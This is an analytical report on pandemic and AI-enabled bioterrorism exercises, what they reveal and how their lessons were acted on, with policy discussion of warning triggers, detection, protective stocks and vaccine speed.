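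The same participants faced the same virus in both moves, but their priorities changed because the organisers gave them new information and a different problem to solve. A comparison of the Munich result with RAND's should show the same effect. Participants asked how to prevent the next attack will recommend safeguards, while those responding to an outbreak in progress will request surveillance and supplies.

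### How the script fixes the death toll

The organisers wrote the figure of 60 million deaths into the story, so it is not a finding. Deloitte, a consulting firm, built the epidemic model for the Munich exercise, and Severance and colleagues publish its assumptions. Some came from real outbreaks. Each infected person at first infects 2.4 others, a number taken from outbreaks of a related natural virus in 2022. After 30 days, masks and distancing cut transmission by 40%, an estimate based on Covid-19, so each person then infects 1.44 others (2.4 × 0.6) and the epidemic keeps growing.

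If those measures had cut transmission by two-thirds, each infected person would have infected only 0.8 others, and the outbreak would have shrunk. A country might achieve that with better masks or cleaner indoor air, or might not reach even 40% if people were tired of restrictions. The case for preparedness depends heavily on the assumed reduction, which the participants did not choose.

The designers also decided how deadly the virus was. One infection in ten leads to respiratory failure, and everyone who then goes without a ventilator dies. Nine in ten of these patients seek treatment, and 95% of those who get a ventilator survive. With enough ventilators for everyone who sought one, the death rate among all those infected would be

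10% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 1.45%

which is about 12 million deaths among the 857 million cases. Most of the other 48 million deaths follow from the assumed shortage of ventilators. The same virus and the same number of infections could therefore support a story about how much hospital capacity matters.

The designers had the vaccine arrive on day 400, when it could barely reduce the toll in the final move. They assumed that it worked perfectly but that the world could give only four million doses a day. At that pace, giving everyone one dose would take more than five years. Severance and colleagues describe four million a day as close to the peak rate for Covid-19 vaccines, but health services gave about nine billion Covid-19 doses in 2021, or roughly 25 million a day. At that rate, everyone could get one dose in less than a year. In the FP Analytics story, a vaccine was ready about seven months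 after the first reports, and the pandemic slowed. Neither exercise shows how quickly a vaccine would come in practice.

The scenario is still reasonable for an exercise, which needs a crisis serious enough to be worth discussing. But its numbers can mislead when people repeat them as estimates. Sixty million deaths is about 24 times the average of 2.5 million per epidemic in Righetti's model, so the Munich scenario belongs among the rare, very severe outcomes.

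### Plausible stories and probable ones

Severance and colleagues' first finding is that technical and counterterrorism experts consider the scenario plausible and deeply worrying. The participants had good reason to take it seriously. They recalled the failures of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda and thought that AI might help a future group succeed. Several also noted that materials, equipment and practical skill would still be obstacles.

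However, scenarios described as "plausible" can differ widely in probability. People tend to find a story more convincing as it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Spending an hour on a vivid scenario with invented news broadcasts is poor preparation for judging how likely it is.

The experts who reviewed Righetti's model had no such story to react to, and they split into two camps on whether a design capable of starting an epidemic already existed. The Munich group agreed much more broadly that the threat was realistic. This may partly reflect what its members knew and partly the question they were asked, because it is easier to agree that something could happen than to say whether the means already exist. The agreement gives planners no reason to move from the 0.3% that forecasters gave for 2028.

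### Who takes part and who writes the report

Organisers choose the participants, and people who accept an invitation to an exercise on AI and biological weapons probably worry about the subject more than most. None of the fourteen participants in Munich wanted to wait, but this is weaker evidence than it would be from a random sample of experts, because NTI had invited them to discuss how to prevent a catastrophe. Two of them worked for Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, one as its chief executive, and another was a former president of NTI. Several participants cited the DNA industry's voluntary screening as a model for AI developers. They may well be right, but a group with more critics of that industry might have questioned the screening more closely.

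RAND's series draws on more people but has a similar problem. Smith and colleagues invited officials whose work touched on AI or national security, then added people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's experts. In their four sessions on the cyberattack scenario, 33 of the 50 players were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and the rest were current or former officials. An analyst playing a cabinet secretary can think clearly about policy without feeling the pressures a real secretary would face from the president, the press or a department's lawyers.

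The organisers also prepare the options. In Munich they supplied six measures, and in RAND's usual format the fictional staff bring proposals for the group to discuss. Participants can suggest other policies, but two hours leaves little time to devise a new one.

Writing the report gives organisers still more influence. Kevin O'Prey, who facilitated the Munich exercise, co-wrote its report, and two of his co-authors work for NTI. They attribute views to groups such as "several participants" or "most participants", which leaves room for judgement about what to emphasise. They say openly that the four recommendations are their own and may not match what participants thought. These call for research on safeguards, government institutes for AI safety and security, a global platform to share good practice, and the use of AI in defence against pandemics. The third includes more support for a forum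 that NTI set up. FP Analytics likewise kept control of its findings, but CEPI supported the work, and the 100-day vaccine goal features prominently in it.

These interests are public and do not make the advice wrong, but they are a reason to judge each recommendation on evidence from outside the exercise, not on how many distinguished people took part.

### What a comparison would need

Nobody reran the Munich scenario with a well-prepared Ankovia, so there is nothing to compare the result with. Comparison is easier with RAND's format because the sessions are short and repeatable. Organisers could randomly assign half of the groups a version in which the attackers used a freely downloadable model, and the other half a version in which they used a company's private model. If the two halves gave different advice about restricting models, the difference would probably come from the type of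 model used.

Ten sessions would still be too few to detect anything except a very large effect. Suppose four of the five groups given one version recommended restriction, and only one of the five given the other version did. Even if the version made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in ten. Smith and colleagues made small changes between their sessions, but to sharpen the discussion rather than to test the effect of changing one detail.

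Smith and colleagues at RAND plan to wait until they have enough runs of each scenario to look for trends before judging which policies are best. By the time Girven wrote, the team had completed 52 sessions across nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. More sessions would show more reliably what people recommend under pressure, but not whether their recommendations work, because the organisers decide how the virus in the story behaves. If a group orders border closures and the second turn reports that cases have doubled anyway, that result reflects the organisers' assumptions about border closures.

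### Where exercises are useful

Exercises are much better at revealing gaps that organisers can then check against the real world. In RAND's exercise, all four groups wanted to respond to the cyberattack by shutting down infected machines, but realised that the US government had little ability to do so without help from the companies that make and run them. Whether this is true does not depend on the exercise's script, and an official can check it the next morning by finding out which agency has the legal power to order a shutdown and whether it has the companies' phone numbers. Similarly, a health agency can count its respirators to check the gap found in the FP Analytics simulation.

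Unclear authority is especially hard to find by reading plans, because each plan may make sense on its own. An exercise exposes the problem when two participants each assume that the other will decide. Disagreements during an exercise are also useful because they show where evidence is missing. RAND's participants could not agree on whether to restrict models or pursue particular groups, and a government that knows this can gather the missing evidence before it has to decide.

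An operational exercise goes further by making people use their real systems. The WHO ran one, Exercise Polaris II, on 22 and 23 April 2026. According to allAfrica's *Practicing Today for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026), it involved 26 countries and territories and 600 health emergency experts, who responded to a fictional bacterium spreading across the world. NDTV's *WHO Simulates Global Outbreak Response To Boost Readiness For The Next Pandemic* reports that countries activated their emergency structures and tried out AI tools for workforce planning. Organisers can time how long a ministry takes to answer an alert, whereas participants in a discussion can only estimate it. However, a ministry that answered quickly in April, on a date everyone knew beforehand, may not do so on a holiday weekend.

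Finding a gap in preparedness helps only if someone has the money and authority to close it, and an after-action report provides neither. Several governments held pandemic exercises before Covid-19, so we can check what they did with the results.

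## How exercises and preparedness scores fared in real pandemics

Covid-19 began to spread a little over three years after Britain rehearsed for a flu pandemic and less than three months after an American exercise about a new coronavirus. Four exercises from those years can be compared with the pandemic that followed.

| Exercise | Date | Invented event | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus (UK) | October 2016 | A flu pandemic that could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths in Britain | More than 950 officials and local responders |
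| Clade X (US) | May 2018 | A fringe group releases an engineered virus, and 150 million people die within a year | Ten people playing US leaders |
| Crimson Contagion (US) | January to August 2019 | A flu pandemic that begins in China and is expected to make 110 million Americans ill | Federal agencies, states, hospitals and companies |
| Event 201 (US) | October 2019 | A new coronavirus that kills 65 million people | Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health |

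### What Cygnus found

Cygnus was more like an operational exercise than a discussion. Public Health England, then the country's health protection agency, ran it over three days. Participants worked from their usual offices, contacted one another by phone and email, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it.

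Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) judged the command structure sound but the country's plans and capability "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of who would do what. Some plans named organisations that no longer existed, and some bodies had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Officials made decisions about mass burials and rationing treatment without considering how the public might react.

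Exercise Cygnus produced one especially accurate warning. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could cope. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, many without a Covid-19 test. The responders had worried about capacity, but the discharged patients could also bring the infection with them.

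### The American exercises

Clade X is the closest of the four to an AI-enabled attack, although its scenario did not involve AI. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), a group that wanted to reduce the human population claimed responsibility for a respiratory disease that had appeared in Germany and Venezuela, and investigators confirmed that the group's scientists had engineered the virus. The organisers set out six goals for the United States, including a national plan for using every hospital and clinic in a catastrophe, and an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risk.

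Their most ambitious goal was to have vaccines and drugs quickly. *Implications of Clade X for National Policy*, a background paper for the exercise, called for enough for the whole country within a few months of recognising a new disease. Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to reach their first authorisations in Western countries, and longer to reach most people.

Crimson Contagion, which tested the government itself, built up from an internal discussion at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in January 2019 to a four-day exercise in August, in which agencies carried out their real roles (City of Chicago, 2019). The exercise exposed confusion over who was in charge and a shortage of American factories making protective equipment. HuffPost, citing a *New York Times* report, says that a draft assessment found the country unprepared and that the Trump administration did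 little about many of the lessons. HHS released its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) four months after a freedom-of-information request in May 2020.

The accusation of neglect is weaker for the United States than for Britain, because Crimson Contagion finished in August 2019, about five months before the first American Covid-19 case. No government could have rebuilt its mask industry in that time, but the department could have settled who was in charge.

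Event 201 came closest to naming the right disease, though coronaviruses were an obvious choice after SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome). The organisers, who included the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, chose the discussion topics in advance, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *About the Event 201 exercise*. They recommended larger stockpiles, more support for vaccine development and action against false information, all of which proved relevant. They also urged countries to keep travel and trade going, but several of the places that did best in 2020 restricted travel early.

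### Lessons that officials left unfinished

The government had over three years to act on Exercise Cygnus before the pandemic. *About Exercise Cygnus*, published by Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, states that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and took forward actions on each. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, cites a progress table showing that 14 of the 22 were still incomplete in June 2020. Both statements can be true, because the government may have started work on every recommendation without finishing most of them. In Scotland, 8 of the 22 were incomplete when the pandemic began.

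Officials had drafted emergency legislation, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act in 2020, and had done some of the planning for large numbers of deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care or reviewing the national pandemic strategy. Exercises seem to lead more easily to documents than to beds or laboratories, because a small team can draft a bill but extra capacity needs staff and money every year.

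Hallett traces the delay through the committees. The ministerial group that commissioned the follow-up work met in February 2017 and never again. The board in charge of the work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By then the programme was already running late. Two ministers told the Inquiry that the Brexit work had helped by bringing in about 15,000 staff, and other evidence showed that it had enlarged medicine stockpiles. The Brexit work may have helped, but it was preparation for a different emergency.

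Secrecy made it easier to leave the work unfinished, because people who could have complained did not know that plans were missing. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report in 2020 only because another organisation had gone to court.

An exercise on a coronavirus produced even less. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak with 50 confirmed MERS cases in England and 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a paper on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The department never assigned the actions to anyone. Nobody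 wrote the paper on South Korea, and the association of councils did not learn about the exercise until 2022.

### Planning for the wrong disease

Hallett's best-known conclusion is that Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2019 risk assessment gave a "reasonable worst case" of 820,000 deaths for pandemic flu and 200 for any other new infectious disease. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, about a quarter of the flu figure and more than 1,100 times the figure for other new diseases.

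The low figure came from SARS, which killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and nobody in Britain. Because planners used SARS as their only model for new diseases, they had no reason to prepare for one that spread as widely as flu. They set up excellent care for a handful of patients, with eight beds in England for dangerous airborne infections, and expected to trace the contacts of a few hundred people at most.

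The flu strategy, written in 2011, was also nearly useless for stopping a pandemic. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. For 67 million people, that gives

67 million × 50% × 2.5% = about 837,500 deaths

The strategy described how services would cope with deaths on that scale. It treated containing a new virus as almost certainly impossible and did not consider suppression, meaning measures strong enough to make an outbreak shrink. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this was a worse mistake than planning for flu. He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he had an interest in blaming what he inherited, but its text supports his criticism.

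Cygnus could not have exposed this mistake. In a reply published by Parallel Parliament (2020), a website of parliamentary records, the government said the exercise was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. It began in week seven of its imagined pandemic, after the best chance of containment had gone. Hallett found that no exercise in the UK before 2020 had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

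Flu is a misleading model because so many defences against it already exist. Manufacturers produce flu vaccines every year and can switch to a new strain, and governments stockpile flu drugs. Britain had neither a vaccine nor a proven drug for Covid-19, so it needed measures that the flu plan had neglected. SARS would also have been a misleading model. People with SARS mostly spread it once they were visibly ill, so isolating patients worked well. Covid-19 often spread from people without symptoms, so copying the SARS response would have missed many infectious people, although its laboratories and contact tracers would still have been useful.

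An engineered agent could make this problem worse. The history of a virus family is a weaker guide if someone has altered one of its members, and an attacker can choose an agent that a country has no vaccine against. Attackers could also release it in several cities at once, leaving no single outbreak to contain. Planners can respond by building what Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, called "the building blocks of lots of different capabilities", such as laboratories that can run any test, trained contact tracers and spare hospital beds. These capabilities still have limits. Laboratories can't run a new test until someone designs it, and masks do little against a disease that spreads through food or water.

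### Countries that had learned from SARS and MERS

South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterwards the government added isolation beds and linked public and private laboratories so they could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 those laboratories began finding Covid-19 cases almost at once. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, restricted travel early, traced people who might have been exposed and ordered them to quarantine. Taiwan recorded fewer than ten Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and South Korea about 900, while the UK recorded more than 70,000.

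This is some of the best evidence that preparedness can work, but it comes from only two places. Much of Hallett's account of them relies on Jeremy Hunt, Britain's health secretary from 2012 to 2018, who now regrets that his department did not study them. Both places had other advantages, including a public used to wearing masks. Experience with SARS did not guarantee good preparation. Toronto had the largest SARS outbreak outside Asia, yet Canada entered 2020 short of usable masks.

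The 2009 swine flu pandemic was so mild in Britain that hospitals were never severely tested and many stockpiles went unused. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response in 2010, warned that a worse pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. Hallett thinks the mild outbreak gave the government a false sense of security.

Earlier preparation helped most with vaccines. Scientists had spent years on vaccine platforms, which keep most of the production process the same and change only the part that identifies the virus. Research on MERS had also taught them how to keep a coronavirus's spike protein in a shape that trains the immune system well. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and Moderna began its first human trial on 16 March. Oxford University adapted a platform that it had already tried against MERS.

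Luck played a part, because scientists had already studied close relatives of the virus. A platform shortens the work of designing and making a vaccine, but researchers still need to know which part of an unfamiliar virus to target. Decades of work on HIV have not produced an effective vaccine. For an engineered agent, the benefit of a platform would depend on how much scientists already knew about the agent's natural relatives.

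South Korea and Taiwan benefited more from the vaccines than Britain did because they kept infections low in 2020, which delayed most of their cases until many people had been vaccinated. Their containment saved lives even though it was temporary. Toner similarly argues that limited restriction of AI can be worthwhile if someone uses the time to build defences.

### The Global Health Security Index

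If capacity matters, countries with more of it should have lost fewer people. This can be checked against the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security compiled with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published in October 2019. The index gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and for their health systems and political risks. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2.

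Both countries then had very high death tolls, and the index came to symbolize misplaced confidence. In 2020 Haider and colleagues found no correlation between a country's score and its speed in detecting Covid-19 or its death rate. Abbey and colleagues found that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded. Some early comparisons found that countries with higher scores recorded more deaths.

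Countries with high scores look worse than they are for two reasons. They tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 is far more dangerous for old people. They also test more and keep better death records. The following example shows how both could hide a real benefit, using invented countries where 5% of infected people over 65 die, compared with 0.1% of younger infected people.

| | High-scoring country | Low-scoring country |
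|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Share of people infected | 20% | 40% |
| Actual deaths per million | 2,160 | 1,184 |
| Share of deaths recorded | All | A quarter |
| Recorded deaths per million | 2,160 | 296 |
| Deaths per million if both had the older population | 2,160 | 4,320 |

The high-scoring country kept infections to half the other country's level but recorded about seven times as many deaths per million. With both distortions corrected, its death rate is half the other country's.

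In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues applied corrections of this kind to real data. They measured each country's toll by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, which include many Covid-19 deaths that doctors did not record. They then compared that toll with the one expected from the country's age structure. Countries with higher scores had lower mortality by this measure.

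The result is a good reason not to dismiss the index, but it doesn't prove that the capacities it counts saved lives. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, excess deaths are estimates in countries with poor records, and richer countries have advantages besides preparedness. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries by Bollyky and colleagues, which also adjusted for age, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. The study also adjusted for national income, which could hide some of the benefit of preparedness if countries are better prepared partly because they can pay for it.

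The United States did worse than its score predicted, even after either correction. The index measured the country's laboratories and plans but could not measure whether leaders would use them well or the public would follow their advice. It did contain one clear warning, a ranking near the bottom for access to health care, but the overall score hid that weakness.

### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, Britain's next big exercise, avoided several of Cygnus's faults. It involved thousands of people from all four nations, and its main days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. They covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new disease, according to a ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025). Cygnus had skipped emergence and containment. Pegasus's fictional pathogen was an enterovirus, so officials could not rely on plans for flu or Covid-19. Enteroviruses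 usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

The government has used early findings in DHSC's new *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the 2011 flu document. The strategy includes support for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stockpiles of laboratory chemicals, according to the trade publication National Health Executive. Exercise Alice and Covid-19 exposed gaps in these areas. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the investment at about £1 billion.

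The promises and funding so far go beyond what followed Cygnus in its first year, but they have not yet produced capacity. DHSC's *UK government approach to implementing the strategy (England only)* sets 2030 as the date for improving the country's capabilities. It also states that the strategy is not a pandemic response plan and does not assign operational roles. Unclear roles were among the main problems identified in Cygnus.

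Publication has also been slow. Hallett recommended that governments publish an exercise's findings within three months of its end and an action plan within six. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a recovery phase would follow in the summer and the full report in winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Councils and hospitals would therefore wait more than a year for the full findings from the autumn of 2025. The government can argue that the exercise did not finish until the recovery phase, but the lessons about containment did not depend on a later discussion of recovery.

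### From exercises to capacity

The UK Government has accepted that the country was less prepared than it should have been. Hallett concludes that it would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on the lessons of earlier exercises. The record supports her on testing and contact tracing, which exercises and reviews had raised since 2003. It is harder to say how many deaths acting on those lessons would have prevented, because the government would also have had to use the new capacity quickly and well.

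Her recommendations mostly aim to make inaction visible. They include a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, independent red teams to challenge assumptions, and action plans that name the body responsible for each step. Under such rules, Alice's action plan would have had to name a body responsible for the South Korean paper. Publishing plans doesn't fund them, however. Between 2009 and January 2020 the government committed only about £3.8 million to nine research projects kept ready for a pandemic, an average of roughly £380,000 a year.

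The delays also give a real figure for D, the time a defence takes to build, in the adaptation buffer's timing condition. Forty-four months after Cygnus, officials had completed 8 of its 22 lessons. At that pace, the government would have needed more time than either the few months before open-weight models catch up or an extra year's warning from forecasters. That favours keeping restrictions in place for longer and building general defences before anyone identifies a specific threat.

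Much of the Covid-19 experience applies to a deliberate epidemic, because patients need beds, tests and vaccines whatever the origin of the virus. Early travel restrictions helped Taiwan against a disease arriving from abroad, but they would do little if an attacker released the agent inside the country. In a deliberate epidemic, police would also need evidence from the same patients and laboratories that doctors were relying on, and the attacker might strike again. Of the four exercises, only Clade X included a deliberate release, and the response to Covid-19 could not show how well governments would handle one.

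South Korea and Taiwan also made their changes after real outbreaks had killed people. Governments can't count on learning from a small engineered outbreak before a large one, so exercises would have to motivate officials as well as teach them. Publicity is one of the few ways to keep officials working on the lessons, but Hallett's publication rule makes an exception for national security. Exercises about biological attacks are the most likely to qualify, because a published list of weaknesses would help an attacker. Governments could still share the full findings with the hospitals and councils that have to act on them, and give a parliamentary committee the power to check that they have.

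## Emergency plans and the capacity to carry them out

A working emergency plan settles, before anything happens, the questions that officials would otherwise argue over while an outbreak grows.

| Part of the plan | What officials settle beforehand |
|---|---|
| Warning signs | Which observation sets off which action |
| Decision-makers | Who orders the action, and who steps in if that person is away |
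| Detection | Who looks for an unfamiliar disease, where and how often |
| Protection before a vaccine | Where the masks are, and who gets them first |
| Medical countermeasures | Which tests, drugs and vaccines to start on, with trial sites and factories already under contract |
| Attribution | How investigators will establish whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who caused it |
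| Communication | Who speaks to the public, and what they say while the facts are uncertain |

### Warning signs that trigger action

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi, a doctor who led biosecurity work in the Biden White House, describes a case in which a trigger agreed in advance worked. In 2023 he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. If the virus was spreading between people, the United States would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because officials had agreed that the warning sign would be sustained transmission between people. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years and found no unusual rise.

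A trigger of this kind pairs something observable with a specific action, and officials agree on both in advance. It guards against ignoring a real emergency or escalating a false one. Panjabi argues that nobody has set such triggers for AI and biology, and he proposes three.

| Evidence that would count | Action that Panjabi pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training used AI to solve an experimental problem that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test AI models before release |
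| Someone ordered a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA maker, or ran it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace designs |
| AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA makers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers screen more widely |

A chatbot answering a dangerous question would not trigger any of these. Panjabi is watching for signs that AI's knowledge is turning into laboratory ability, where the trials so far have found that AI helps least.

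His proposed actions are weaker than his triggers. In the Cambodian case the trigger would have released money within days, but a government must take most of the actions in the table beforehand to notice the trigger at all. Without a way to trace designs, for instance, a DNA maker could not tell that a sequence came from an AI tool. In a fuller plan, the company would then hold the order, the police and the health ministry would hear about it the same day, and scientists would check which existing vaccines might work against the sequence.

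The triggers also need numerical thresholds. Novices with AI help have already outscored specialists on the virology test, but officials could disagree about whether this meets the first trigger, because a written test is not an experiment. The forecasters who followed the Active Site trial supplied a possible threshold, a repeat of the trial in which a quarter of the AI-assisted novices completed the core tasks. A government could write that result into its plan now, along with what it would do as soon as a trial produced it.

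The companies have no such binding threshold. In October 2026 President Trump and the leaders of some of the largest American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi points out that the accord leaves the companies largely free to judge when a risk has become serious enough to act on.

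### Who decides

Triggers do little if nobody has the job of acting on them. About 30 people at the White House worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarises *Washington Post* reporting. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. It also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and the National Security Council's health security unit, and broke up offices that dealt with biological threats in the intelligence and homeland security departments.

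Some of this capacity has come back. The administration reopened the pandemic office in the spring of 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By August, the White House was starting a project that brought together its cybersecurity office and a senior health official, and OpenAI had briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks. A White House official told the *Post* that the administration had been developing policy for over a year. Outside experts still thought the effort was too small. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore White House capacity and update the national strategies. An office that reopens during an outbreak has to recruit staff and rebuild its links with other agencies when it already needs them.

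Britain gives each goal in its biological security strategy a lead department. For example, the Cabinet Office is responsible for tested response plans, and the health department and its security agency are responsible for developing vaccines within 100 days. A parliamentary committee therefore knows which department to question, but a hospital would also need an emergency contact it could reach at any hour.

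### What 30 days are worth

The invented case counts from the Munich exercise can show the value of an early decision. Cases rose from 54,712 on 15 July to 363,333 on 12 August, 28 days later. If the growth was steady, the doubling time T satisfies

2^(28 ÷ T) = 363,333 ÷ 54,712 = 6.64

which makes T about 10.3 days. Thirty days hold 2.9 doublings, so cases multiply by about 7.6. A government that acted on 13 July instead of 12 August would have faced about 48,000 cases, roughly one-eighth as many.

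A difference of that size determines which tools still work. According to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), Britain's new Amplify laboratory should process 13,000 samples in eight hours once it is fully running. That is 39,000 a day if staff work around the clock. If health workers tested ten contacts of every case, the laboratory would need 12 days to process the samples from 48,000 cases. With 363,000 cases it would need about three months, and by then the results would be useless.

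How much of the advantage lasts depends on what the government does next. If its measures stop the growth, the eightfold gap remains. If they only stretch the doubling time to 20 days, the early starter has a little over a third as many cases as the late starter on any later date, and reaches any given case count about four weeks later. The arithmetic also holds only for the early weeks. At a steady ten-day doubling, the Munich outbreak would have passed 857 million cases in early December, but in the script it reached that total the following August.

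Those 30 days can come from faster decisions. In the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, 138 days passed between the first reports to the World Health Organization (WHO) and the declaration of an international emergency. In 2026 the gap was 12 days for an outbreak of Bundibugyo, a species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine, according to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026). Lurie and Kelland both work for the vaccine coalition CEPI. The quick declaration did not contain the outbreak. By 13 September the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). The 12 days also exclude any time the virus spread before the first report, which only better detection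 can shorten.

### Finding an outbreak nobody expected

Most laboratory tests look for one named microbe, so they miss an agent that nobody thought to test for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can pick up an unfamiliar or engineered pathogen. Eighteen British hospital sites now use it for severe respiratory illness, and the government plans to expand to 30. The average time to diagnosis is seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The government's wastewater programme covers 31 sites but tests for 12 priority pathogens, so it could miss a new agent outside that list.

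Officials also have to see the results in one place. Britain's Biothreats Radar combines outbreak reports for 14 departments and agencies, which used it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), recommends a nationwide monitoring system for the United States, with legal deadlines for detection and a dedicated fund that releases emergency money automatically. The fund is closer to Panjabi's Cambodian trigger than most proposals are, because the money would move without a new vote in Congress.

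The US Army's updated biodefence strategy aims to prepare soldiers to fight and win in places affected by biological threats by 2035, according to Defense One's *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*. According to the strategy, the Army used to treat biodefence as a job for specialists. One of the Army's main tools is a sequencing kit no bigger than a printer. It runs from a laptop with no internet connection and can classify a sample as a known threat or a new one. Results take about a day, whereas sending samples back to the United States took weeks. An Army microbiologist says that soldiers without scientific degrees already run the equipment unsupervised. The kits would be just as useful in a remote clinic. However, samples from the field often contain dust, fibres and animal tissue, which make analysis harder.

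### Protection before there is a vaccine

At the Munich growth rate, 1,000 cases become about 860,000 in 100 days. If masks, cleaner air and distancing make cases take twice as long to double, the total after 100 days is about 29,000, and if they make it take three times as long, about 9,500. Even with a very fast vaccine, the number of cases therefore depends on what people do while they wait for it.

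Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, published by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, give a reason to buy this protection early. They argue that AI tools for biology may keep improving at the pace of software, but physical protective equipment does not, since a better model doesn't make a mask factory run faster.

Britain plans to refill its stocks of protective equipment, sign supply contracts in advance and improve its distribution plans. It spends much less on inventing better protection. A 2026 competition run for the Cabinet Office offered up to £2 million in total, according to UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats*. Slides from the UK government (2026) list protective systems that do not rely on drugs as only one of the competition's three subjects.

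### The 100 Days Mission and where AI helps

CEPI promotes the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Modellers estimate that a Covid-19 vaccine on that schedule could have saved more than eight million lives, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*. Speeding up one step in the process can save at most the time that step takes.

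| Step | What AI can do | What still sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Propose and rank candidates within days | Knowing which part of an unfamiliar virus to target |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Reduce the number of designs that fail | Growing cells and waiting for animals to respond |
| Human trials | Draft regulatory filings and search records for problems | Recruiting volunteers, waiting for immunity to develop and seeing enough infections to measure protection |
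| Manufacturing | Help to tune the process | Factories, raw materials and quality checks |
| Distribution | Predict where doses will run short | Cold storage, staff and public trust |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a response takes 300 days: 10 for design, 50 for laboratory and animal tests, 120 for trials, and 120 for manufacturing and distribution. An AI system that makes design ten times faster saves nine days, or 3% of the total. Cutting the trials by a third saves 40 days. Nine days still matter in a fast epidemic, since cases growing at the Munich rate would rise by more than 80% in that time, but money spent on trials and factories saves far more time.

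AI has made progress in vaccine design. The British government says that a team at the University of Cambridge has produced the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, which is meant to protect against whole families of viruses, starting with coronaviruses. A vaccine that covered a family could be stored before an outbreak began, which would save time on every step in the table.

In the Ebola outbreak of 2026, CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. Researchers gave trial volunteers the first doses 80 days after the first reported case, in Phase 1 studies, which check safety and immune response in small groups. That left 20 days of the 100-day target, even though scientists already had vaccines against a related Ebola virus to build on.

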